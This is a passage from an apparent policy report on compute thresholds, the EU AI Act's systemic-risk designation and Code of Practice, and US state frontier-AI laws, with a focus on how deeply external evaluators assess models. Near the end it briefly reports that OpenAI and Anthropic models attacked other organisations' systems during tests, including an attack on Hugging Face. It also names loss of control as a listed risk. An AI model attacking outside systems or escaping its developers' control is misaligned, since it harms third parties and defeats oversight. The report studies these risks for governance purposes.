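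The table shows what each rate would mean for a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today.

| Yearly improvement | Compute needed three years later | Time until it falls below 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10^24 | About 25 months |
| 6 times | 4.6 × 10^23 | About 15 months |
| 16 times | 2.4 × 10^22 | About 10 months |
| 60 times | 4.6 × 10^20 | About 7 months |

The last row is hard to believe. Two or three A100s could perform 4.6 × 10^20 operations in a week, and so little hardware seems very unlikely to reproduce a frontier model soon. MIRI's figure comes from too short a period to extrapolate over three years. But even if the compute needed fell only threefold a year, a capability that now takes 10^26 FLOP would fall below the EU threshold in a little over two years.

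Lowering the threshold to cover efficient new models would also bring in older models that were much less capable for the same compute. To offset a threefold annual improvement in training efficiency, the EU would have to lower its threshold from 10^25 FLOP to about 3.7 × 10^23 in three years. Epoch AI estimates that the smallest of the Llama 3 models, which Meta released in 2024, took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP to train, so the new threshold would cover it even though its capabilities hadn't changed.

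Heim and Koessler see reasons both to raise and to lower the compute threshold. Better efficiency is a reason to lower it, but it also allows more small companies and academics to train models near the threshold, which raises the cost of oversight. If assessors learn that models of a certain size are safe, regulators should raise the threshold.

### How many models cross each line

In July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of one model available in the EU whose developer had officially reported using at least 10^25 FLOP, and thought there might be a handful of others. Epoch AI later listed 33 models at that level, including some released up to mid-2025, and couldn't rule out another 22. It put only two above 10^26 FLOP: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26.

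The number of models above compute thresholds should rise quickly, since training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold each year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP (range 103 to 306) and 81 above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects 10 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030.

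A fixed threshold can thus cover a growing number of models that are no longer near the frontier, while missing efficient models with abilities that once required a huge training run. External assessors couldn't examine every model above the threshold in depth. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimates that specialised non-profits and government institutes probably have only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety assessment. With 300 staff, there would be fewer than two for each of 165 models.

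### Other ways to draw the line

A threshold could move automatically. Hooker would set it at a percentile of the models released each year and use an index of several measures instead of compute alone. Heim and Koessler mention a threshold one order of magnitude below the largest training run so far. Either approach would limit the number of models that assessors must examine, but a dangerous model could leave the tier just because other developers had trained larger ones.

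"Effective compute" adjusts the amount of training compute for better algorithms. If a new method halves the compute needed to reach a given level of performance, a model trained with it has twice as much effective compute as actual compute. This accounts directly for falling compute requirements, but calculating it requires choosing a measure of performance and testing the finished model on it. Heim and Koessler recommend it for companies' internal use but not yet for regulation.

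Brundage and colleagues consider a model or system to be at the frontier if its performance on a broad set of general tests is no more than a year behind the best. A model that matches GPT-5 therefore qualifies however little compute it took to train. But the developer has to train the model before anyone can tell whether it qualifies. The group also grows when progress is fast, because the more the best scores rise in a year, the further a model can trail the leader and still qualify. An unchanged model eventually leaves the group as the leaders improve, even if it can still help someone build a weapon.

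Spending is easier to establish in advance. The cost of a single training run adds little information beyond the compute used, since it mostly reflects that compute and the price of chips. A developer's total research spending also covers experiments and synthetic data production. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research computing grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, while the final training run for its main model probably shrank. A threshold on research spending would have captured this growth, unlike a threshold on the final run.

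A spending threshold usually leads to regulation by company, in which a developer's duties cover all its models. Assessors could then examine a small but capable model, or one used only internally, without first arguing about its compute. A company also can't escape these duties by dividing the work among several models. But this approach identifies developers rather than dangerous models, so it could miss a small firm that makes a hazardous biological tool. Assessors would still have to decide which of a large company's models deserve the most attention.

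Thresholds based on compute, revenue or spending are still more common in regulation than thresholds based on capability, because they are easier to administer and companies can predict whether they will be covered. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a useful threshold as a compromise between what ought to be scrutinized and what a regulator can measure.

### Triggering an assessment or setting its depth

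Using compute to trigger an assessment is different from using it to determine how deep the assessment should be. Hooker concludes that compute thresholds in their current form are likely to fail to mitigate risk. Heim and Koessler reply that she misunderstands the purpose of the thresholds, which is only to serve as an initial filter. They would use compute to decide which models need notification, evaluation and a few precautions, and would let the developer drop precautions that prove unnecessary. They argue that cruder measures should carry less burdensome and less final requirements. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) also opposes using compute thresholds directly for high-stakes decisions. Even *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, a critical essay, accepts them as a temporary way to get the leading developers to talk to government, though not as a basis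 for more robust regulation.

The evidence supports using training compute to trigger an assessment much better than it supports using compute to set the assessment's depth. Suppose two models are each trained with 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. One developer trains mostly on computer code, while the other spends much of the compute teaching its model dozens of languages. The first model may be far better at finding software flaws and need weeks of testing for that ability, while the second may need only an afternoon. Their compute can justify a first look at both, but it can't justify that difference in testing time. Doubling either model's compute wouldn't show that its assessors need twice the time, or which extra tests they should run.

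The two roles also differ in the consequences of a mistake. If a compute threshold triggers a brief screening and the model turns out to be harmless, the developer and the assessors lose a little time. If the same threshold triggers the deepest assessment, they could lose months, and another model may go unexamined. This favours setting a low threshold and starting with a brief screening of the models above it.

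Even a low compute threshold would miss some dangerous models, so other criteria should also trigger an assessment. Brundage and colleagues suggest several thresholds, any one of which would be enough, with one based on general capabilities and others on specific risks. A protein-design model trained with only 10^23 FLOP could then receive an initial assessment because of what it can do. They also consider letting technically knowledgeable regulators quickly exempt models, which would help spare large, harmless ones that exceed a compute threshold. They treat the choice of threshold separately from the rigour of the audit, and think that a different threshold would not greatly change their proposed auditing process.

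## The EU's systemic-risk designation

The EU AI Act places extra duties on the provider of a model that reaches its threshold of 10^25 FLOP, meaning the company that puts the model on the EU market. The Act specifies little about what external assessors must examine, or how deeply. Most of that detail comes from a voluntary code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025.

### Two routes to designation

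Under the Act, a systemic risk must meet three conditions. It must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or through harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products and services built on the model.

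*Article 51*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, provides two routes to designation. A model qualifies if technical tools such as benchmarks show that it has high-impact capabilities, which are presumed if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model that it judges to have equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts.

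For the second route, the Commission must consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. The list, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII*, begins with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the compute. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, notes that a model below the threshold may still pose systemic risk through its reach, or through scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps.

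A model that matched frontier capabilities with 6 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute could still enter the systemic-risk tier. A narrow protein-design tool probably couldn't, however dangerous, because Article 51 covers only general-purpose models.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that its model will meet it, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*. The second trigger matters more because it can apply before the model exists. Developers plan their compute in advance, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* notes, so one that schedules a run of 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP should notify the Commission before training the model. If the developer fails to notify it, the Commission can designate the model once it finds out. This procedure satisfies the first condition for a workable tier.

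Providers can contest the presumption when they notify. The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.52* summarises the rule as allowing a provider to argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 require such arguments to rest on the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). But a provider that notifies before training has only forecasts of those capabilities from smaller models, so it usually can't make a strong rebuttal until it can test the model.

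The definition of high-impact capabilities compares a model with the most advanced ones, so a provider could also argue that an older but still dangerous model no longer qualifies. Brundage and colleagues' definition of the frontier has the same weakness.

### What designation makes compulsory

Every provider of a general-purpose model must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, as the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* sets out. Article 55 also requires providers of designated models to evaluate them, assess and mitigate their systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their infrastructure against cyberattack.

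Article 55 doesn't require outsiders to do any of this, so a provider could use its own staff to meet the duty to evaluate. Under IEEE 1012, that would be internal IV&V at best.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* turns these duties into procedures. Signing is voluntary, and following the Code doesn't prove that a provider has complied with the Act, but the Commission's AI Office uses the Code to judge signatories. The Code's safety and security chapter applies only to designated models.

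Before releasing such a model, a signatory must identify its systemic risks, analyse each one, and decide whether they are acceptable. These risks always include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of beliefs or behaviour. The signatory must then explain its decision in a Model Report to the AI Office. It must also report incidents quickly, for instance within two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

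The Code also requires a signatory to update its Model Report after release if something materially undermines the case that the risks are acceptable, such as further training, new tools, more computation during use, an incident, or a better method of evaluation. This meets the sixth condition, since both changes to the model and new knowledge about it can trigger reassessment.

### When outsiders must evaluate a model

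The Code requires signatories to have independent external evaluators test a model for its systemic risks, in addition to testing it themselves. It allows two exceptions. The first is when the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as a model that has already been through the assessment process. The second is when the signatory can't find a qualified evaluator despite an early, serious search, such as a public call open for 20 business days.

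A signatory that uses the second exception must allow for the extra uncertainty from having no external evaluation when it decides whether the risks are acceptable, and must justify the exception in its Model Report. The exception could still become important, because providers will be competing for the same small pool of evaluators.

Evaluators qualify if they have expertise in the risk, have experience testing models, protect information properly, and agree to keep commercial secrets. They must not depend on the signatory financially, operationally or managerially, and must be free to reach their own conclusions. These requirements resemble those of classical IV&V, but financial independence is weaker because the signatory chooses the evaluators and provides their resources.

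The resources are the most detailed part of the rule. The Code makes signatories provide evaluators with:

- Adequate access to the model. Where appropriate, this includes its activations and gradients (the internal values it computes when running and when learning), its raw output scores and its written reasoning. It also includes the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a "helpful-only" model that doesn't refuse requests.
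- Information such as the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives the model), relevant training data and earlier test results.
- Time to design, debug, run and analyse the tests. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example that is appropriate for most risks and methods.
- Enough computing power, staff and engineering support to repeat tests and fix the software bugs or refusals that would make a model look weaker than it is.

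The version of a model with the fewest safeguards matters most for the depth of an assessment. Evaluators who see only the public version can't easily tell whether the model is unable to write a working cyberattack or refuses to. The Code also requires testers to try at least as hard to bring out the model's abilities as the relevant attackers would, which is close to grading the model by its worst credible use.

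The Code does scale the testing of safeguards. The more a decision to release depends on a safeguard, the more broadly and deeply the signatory must test it.

External testing continues after release. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable released version of the model and to its counterpart with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe. They must not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules on responsible testing, and they normally cannot delay the publication of findings by more than 30 business days. An assessor who runs out of time before the release could therefore finish the work afterward, when the public would already have the model.

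### Risk tiers that each provider writes

The Act has only one tier for systemic risk, but Measure 4.1 of the Code requires each signatory to define further tiers within it for each of the four listed risks. These tiers must be measurable and based on the model's capabilities, though they can also reflect its tendencies or estimates of risk. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. For other systemic risks, a signatory can use different criteria if tiers aren't suitable.

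Suppose a signatory defines three tiers for cyberattacks. A model in the first can explain known software flaws, a model in the second can exploit them without help, and a model in the third can find and exploit new flaws in well-defended systems. If the current model is in the second tier, the signatory needs a way to measure whether the next one has reached the third. It must also leave a safety margin in case its tests miss something or attackers defeat its safeguards.

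Two companies could set different boundaries between tiers, use different numbers of tiers, or label the same ability differently, one as "moderate" and the other as "high". The Code requires each company to explain its choices but doesn't require their tiers to match. Redmill found much the same problem with safety integrity levels.

More importantly, these tiers serve a different purpose from integrity levels. They help a signatory decide whether a risk is acceptable and which safeguards it needs at each level. The Code doesn't specify external tests for each tier. A model that moves from the second cyber tier to the third may need stronger filters and security, but the Code doesn't require that evaluators get ten more days or access to the model's activations.

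The Code does contain a general principle that could fill the gap. One of its recitals, which guide how the commitments are read, says that scrutiny should be proportionate to systemic risk, particularly in the level of detail in documents and reports. Signatories must also run lighter checks throughout a model's life and deepen the assessment if the results warrant it. A sensible provider would therefore arrange deeper external evaluation for a model in a higher tier, but it is much less certain that another provider would arrange the same amount.

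### Does designation fix the minimum tasks?

The third condition for a workable tier is a fixed list of minimum tasks, and designation meets it only in part. Designation makes some kinds of assessment compulsory, including external evaluation for signatories. But it is a single threshold, and above it the depth of assessment depends largely on judgement.

| Part of the assessment | What the Code fixes | What it leaves to judgement |
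|---|---|---|
| Use of outsiders | Required unless one of two exceptions applies | Whether the model is similarly safe, and whether the search was good enough |
| Access | Must be adequate for the evaluation | Which internal values and model versions evaluators see |
| Time | An example of at least 20 business days | When a shorter period is appropriate |
| Effort to bring out abilities | Must match relevant attackers and expected use | Which attackers are relevant, and what they could do |
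| Tests of safeguards | Depth must follow reliance on the safeguard | How much depth a given reliance requires |
| Risk tiers | Measurable, with at least one not yet reached | Their number and boundaries |

Much of this depends on the word "appropriate", which the Code defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, whether through best practices, the state of the art or something more innovative. This describes the purpose of an assessment but doesn't specify how many days an evaluator should ask for. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) criticises the Code on this point and proposes three levels of access to make the term more specific.

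The signatories behind the two models with equal compute, one trained mostly on computer code and the other on dozens of languages, must both consider cyberattacks. The first signatory might give evaluators four weeks with a version that never refuses, because its model is good at finding software flaws. The second might give them one week with the public version. That could be proportionate. But if the signatories swapped arrangements, so that the model better at finding flaws got the shallower test, nothing in the Code would make the mismatch obvious. The AI Office would have to read both Model Reports and argue about what was appropriate.

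IEEE 1012 is also vague about rigour, but it adds compulsory tasks, such as hazard analysis, from one integrity level to the next. The Code has no similar increase in compulsory tasks among designated models.

There is a reasonable case for leaving the terms open, because testing methods change quickly and a list written in 2025 might have required benchmarks that every frontier model now passes. An evaluator studying manipulation also needs different access from one studying cyberattacks. The Code does require evaluations to address each systemic risk, which helps with the fourth condition, that extra work should add confidence about the failure in question. A minimum list could preserve this flexibility if it specified tasks and minimum time and access but let evaluators choose the benchmarks.

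The AI Office could gradually derive such floors from Model Reports. Signatories must describe the access and resources they gave evaluators, explain their choice of evaluators, and supply any available external reports. If the Office found that most cyber evaluations of a certain kind took 25 days and used a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, it could expect a special explanation for anything less. Evaluators could rely on that expectation only if the Office published it.

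Smaller companies may include less detail in their Model Reports to reflect their size and capacity. This saves them money, but it makes the depth of reporting depend on the company as well as on the danger of its model, which complicates the comparison with software integrity levels.

### Terms that exceed current practice

The access terms go beyond what developers usually provide. According to Charnock and colleagues, external evaluators often receive only black-box access, which lets them query a model and read its answers but not examine its internals. They also tend to get days rather than weeks. Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour, and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. That is well short of the Code's 20 working days, but it doesn't prove a breach, since the 20 days are an example and the rule has exceptions.

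Developers have good reasons to object. Charnock and colleagues explain that an evaluator could leak trade secrets, work out a model's size from its output probabilities, or plan a cyberattack using a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests. Someone who tests models for several companies could unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. Companies must also assign staff to set up secure access and answer questions, and a long evaluation can delay a release.

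The security objection is strongest against giving evaluators access to a model's internals and its unprotected versions, which is also the access they most need. But it is a better argument for careful access than for refusal. Evaluators can use a controlled interface that gives them some internal measurements without the weights, and companies in other industries use temporary accounts, secure document rooms and confidentiality agreements. The Code instructs signatories to weigh the security risks of deeper access and protect against them.

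The time evaluation takes is harder to avoid. An evaluator needs days to adapt a test to a new model, find out why it failed, and run it again. A company that releases a model every month can give each one a four-week evaluation before release only by starting well in advance or overlapping the work. The exception for similarly safe models reduces this burden, but not for the releases that add the most capability.

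Some complain that the terms exceed industry norms, but the drafters intended this. The Code defines best practice as what providers of designated models accept as the best methods available, and the state of the art as going beyond that. Under the Code, signatories will often need at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. If the standard followed what providers already did, they could keep it low by collectively giving evaluators very little.

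The experts who chaired the drafting also assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would be subject to the duties, according to their statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the text. They acknowledge difficult trade-offs but call the chapter the best framework of its kind in the world. Their assumption helps them defend it, because month-long evaluations are much easier to justify for a few leading companies than for every provider above a fixed compute threshold.

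### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now request documents, evaluate models, demand corrections and issue fines, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports.

The EU can assess a model externally without the provider's invitation. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office can test a model to check compliance or investigate systemic risks, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to do this. The Commission can demand access through an interface or other technical means, including source code. Draft procedural rules also covered model weights and their hosting infrastructure, according to MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models*.

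These evaluations are closer to classical IV&V, because the Commission decides what to examine and the developer doesn't pick the examiners. But Article 92 allows but does not require the Commission to evaluate a designated model, so evaluation is a check on selected providers rather than a minimum task for the tier.

Most of the large developers have signed the Code. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the external evaluation rule. Meta hasn't signed. It still has to meet Article 55 if it provides a designated model, but it can propose its own way of doing so, and Article 55 doesn't require it to use external evaluators.

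The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. In one set, the AI Office asked about safety, security, monitoring after release and independent external evaluations. In another, it asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. The answers about external evaluations could show how signatories have interpreted "appropriate", if the AI Office publishes what it learns.

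Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible, later confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received requests, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Both American companies had by then admitted that their models had attacked other organisations' systems during tests. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the Commission asked them how many incidents had occurred, where these had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response.

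In the same newsletter, Uuk describes an open letter whose signatories include civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They object that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to verify compute figures and test results. They also urge the Commission to follow up its requests by using the rest of its powers, from evaluations to fines and removing models from the market, which suggests that it had not yet done so.

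Verification on this scale needs staff, and the drafting chairs wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. The Commission has also set up a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and appointed Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford as lead scientific adviser, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. Sixty part-time advisers could help with a few difficult cases, but they couldn't evaluate every designated model.

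The threshold remains 10^25 FLOP in the Commission's consolidated text, which includes the July 2026 amendments. The Commission must change it when necessary to reflect the state of the art. In their statement in the Future of Life Institute's edition, the chairs warned that hundreds of models might exceed the threshold within a few years. They suggested updating it, adding measures of capability, or giving providers a faster way to contest the presumption. They also proposed reviewing the Code regularly, such as every two years, which would put the first review in July 2027.

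Raising the threshold would let assessors concentrate on the leading models, but it would also remove the presumption for every model between the old and new thresholds. Unless the Commission designated them individually or they still had high-impact capabilities, those models would lose all their systemic-risk duties, because the Act has no middle tier with lighter duties.

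## Compute and revenue thresholds in US state law

California, New York and Illinois sort AI developers into two tiers. A company becomes a "frontier developer" by training a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. It becomes a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is any company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it, so a small frontier developer owned by a giant technology company counts as large.

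California adopted this test first, in a September 2025 law (text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, 2025). New York's original bill, the RAISE Act, instead defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models (Hunton, *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, 2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed that bill in December 2025 and an amendment to it in March 2026 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The amendment replaced the spending test with California's definitions (New York State Senate, 2026). The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

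Illinois followed with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It passed the state Senate 52–5 and the House 110–0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine sees a common regulatory model emerging among the states (*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

All three laws are about "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. These laws therefore don't cover a clinic whose translation model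 gets one patient's dose wrong. The clinic isn't a frontier developer either, because companies that only use or build on other companies' models don't qualify (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

### A company on each side of the revenue line

Suppose two companies each train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. At the prices Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024, the computing would cost each about $140 million. One company has $600 million in annual revenue. The other is a startup with $40 million, which paid for the training with investors' money. Investment doesn't count as revenue, so the startup is a frontier developer but not a large frontier developer.

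| Duty | Startup | Established company |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new model | All three states | All three states |
| Report critical safety incidents | All three states | All three states |
| Make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | All three states | All three states |
| Let safety staff report dangers without retaliation | California, Illinois | California, Illinois |
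| Publish and follow a safety framework | None | All three states |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments | None | All three states |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | None | All three states |
| File a disclosure statement and pay a share of the state's costs | None | New York, Illinois |
| Hire an independent auditor every year | None | Illinois |

In its report on a new model, the startup only has to give its website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, the model's intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. It doesn't have to disclose whether anyone has tested the model for dangerous capabilities. The established company must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, and state how far outside evaluators were involved.

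California, New York and Illinois require both large frontier developers and smaller ones to report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control over a model that injures someone. California allows 15 days, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. But the clauses that set civil penalties for breaking these rules apply only to large frontier developers. If a large developer and a smaller one each hid an incident, a state's attorney general could use those clauses to seek up to $1 million from the large developer and nothing from the smaller one.

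Under New York's original test, both companies would have counted as large developers because each spent more than $100 million on training. The switch to revenue moved the startup into the lower tier, although its model is as capable and dangerous as before.

Using the previous year's revenue also causes a delay. If the startup's revenue rises from $40 million in 2028 to $2 billion in 2029, it becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2030. Illinois then gives it 90 days, until 1 April, before it must hire an auditor. By then, customers might have been using its model for more than a year.

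### The Illinois audit

Only Illinois requires external assessment. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* finds no equivalent in California or New York law. Starting on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later, a company must hire a third party each year to audit its compliance with section 10 of the Illinois Act.

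The Act requires an audit of the developer, although DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes this as a requirement for "audits of artificial intelligence (AI) models". Section 10 covers the developer's safety framework, its reports on new models, the summaries of internal risks it sends to the state, and the ban on false statements. The duties to report incidents and protect whistleblowers are in other sections, so the auditor must look at those duties only where the framework deals with them.

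The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe and explain any material deviations, and recommend better ways to ensure compliance. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the developer has put senior people in charge and given them enough authority. The auditor must explain its methods, name the people who did the work, and disclose their conflicts of interest.

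The developer must give the auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of anything it published under the Act. The developer can restrict note-taking and copying, or make the auditor read documents on its premises. The Act doesn't mention access to the model, and it sets no minimum time for the audit. An auditor could argue that it needs to test the model to check a claim the developer has made, but the developer could reply that "materials" means documents. The EU's Code of Practice is much more specific about access and time.

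The independence rules prohibit the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and payment can't depend on the result. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and can switch auditors the next year, so the arrangement falls short of the financial independence in classical IV&V. The auditor must also have demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by hiring such experts.

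Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and the attorney general. Both can ask for access to the report, but the developer can redact that version too. It can remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and must explain its redactions as far as those concerns allow. So the public may learn that an auditor found a deviation, but not what it was.

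A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. An unfavourable audit isn't itself a violation, though it could give the attorney general evidence of one. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, so the prospect of publishing a bad report may be a stronger incentive than the fine.

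### What the auditor compares the developer with

The safety framework, which a large frontier developer writes to explain how it manages catastrophic risks, determines much of what the auditor checks. In all three states, it must cover ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, security of the model's weights, risks from internal use, and the use of third parties to assess risks. New York asks developers to describe these "in detail". None of the states sets the capability thresholds or specifies which version of a model third parties should test, or for how long.

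Suppose two large developers fall under the Illinois Act. The first promises in its framework that outside evaluators will test every new model for four weeks, using a version that never refuses requests. The second promises one week with the public version. The first falls behind schedule and gives its evaluators three weeks, while the second provides the week it promised. An auditor would report a deviation only at the first developer, even though outsiders examined its model far more thoroughly.

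The Act therefore requires an annual audit, but the developer's own promises largely determine how demanding it is. This gives developers a reason to promise less, or to use language too vague to violate easily. The Act discourages this by requiring developers to publish their frameworks and justify any material change within 30 days, so customers, journalists and competitors can see when a developer weakens its commitments. Developers must also describe how they incorporate national and international standards. But describing an approach to a standard is easier than meeting it, and the Act doesn't require the auditor to judge whether the framework is strict enough.

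A compliance audit can reveal things that tests of a model can't. An auditor with access to internal records might discover that the developer cancelled a planned biology test, or approved the release before anyone had reviewed the safeguards. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) reasonably treats the audit as a step beyond self-reporting. But the audit provides little direct evidence about what the model can do, and an auditor could complete it without running the model.

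The first audits in Illinois may also be limited, because the duty to have a framework and the duty to hire an auditor begin on the same day. An auditor who starts early in 2028 will have only a few weeks of compliance with the Illinois rules to examine, though developers that already publish a framework under California's law will have older records to show.

### Rules for auditors in California

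California doesn't require frontier developers to undergo audits, but in September 2026 it passed two laws about auditors. The first, *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to develop criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating independent verification organisations, the kind of bodies that Kalkar and colleagues discuss.

An applicant must show that it is competent and describe the benchmarks and methods it plans to use. The agency must consider whether the applicant can assess risks, has enough technical staff, manages conflicts of interest, and doesn't depend on the companies it assesses. The organisation may accept payment from those companies at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on its conclusions. Once designated, it must report each year on its methods and on relevant changes to its funding. The agency must also set up procedures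 for suspending organisations that, for example, misrepresent their work or have poor cybersecurity.

SB 813 states that no developer has to hire one of these organisations, and the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the framework voluntary. Developers might hire one anyway to reassure customers or prepare for lawsuits. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit of that system under an identified standard is relevant but not conclusive evidence.

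The second law regulates individual auditors and firms. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must open a public registry by 1 January 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may sell or conduct the audits the law covers. SB 813 defines such audits as checks on the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law. A registered auditor must give the company a signed report stating that the audit followed the law's requirements. It can't take on an audit if its interests or relationships would impair its objectivity, and it can't seek a job with the company while taking part in the audit. An earlier version of the bill also banned such jobs for 12 months after the audit, but legislators removed that provision.

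Neither law creates levels of audit. California will decide which organisations are qualified to assess models, but one of them could spend two days on one model and two months on another that is equally dangerous. Each applicant proposes its own methods, so two designated organisations could examine the same model to very different depths. The agency could reduce these differences when it writes its criteria, since the law requires it to consider existing standards and consult working groups of safety experts and engineers from competing companies.

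California's criteria are due on the day the Illinois audit duty begins, and its registry may open a year later, so Illinois developers can't rely on either when they choose their first auditors. In later years, a California designation might help an auditor show the competence that Illinois requires.

### Virginia and the federal government

Virginia has only commissioned a study. Governor Abigail Spanberger signed two identical bills, SB 384 and HB 797, in April 2026, according to Fathom (2026), a group that promotes independent verification organisations. *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (Virginia General Assembly, 2026) directs a legislative commission on technology to evaluate whether the state should develop a framework for such organisations and whether the state could license them, and to report by 1 November 2026. The commission must also consider whether measurable indicators exist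 for determining levels of risk. Virginia would need these before it could match the depth of an assessment to a model's danger.

At the federal level, a discussion draft proposes licensed verification organisations, and developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026. Neither makes an audit compulsory, because the draft has no legal force and the accord is voluntary. Illinois must let developers comply by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state's emergency management agency has designated as equivalent. To qualify, the federal document must require independent audits that are substantially equivalent to those in the Illinois Act, or stricter. Neither the draft nor the accord does this, so neither could currently replace the Illinois audit.

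### Whether revenue can determine depth

The best argument for a revenue threshold is that audits cost money, and a thorough investigation can be expensive even before anyone pays the investigators. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article posted by Senator McNerney's office, reports that the investigation used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models. That would be 1% of the startup's annual revenue but less than 0.1% of the established company's. Paperwork also takes up a larger share of a small company's staff, and if only rich companies could afford to comply, the rules would protect them from competition.

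Revenue has practical advantages too. Companies already calculate it for their accounts, outsiders can often check it, and developers can usually tell in advance whether they will cross the threshold. Higher revenue may also mean wider reach, because a company that earns billions from AI probably has many users whom a faulty model could harm.

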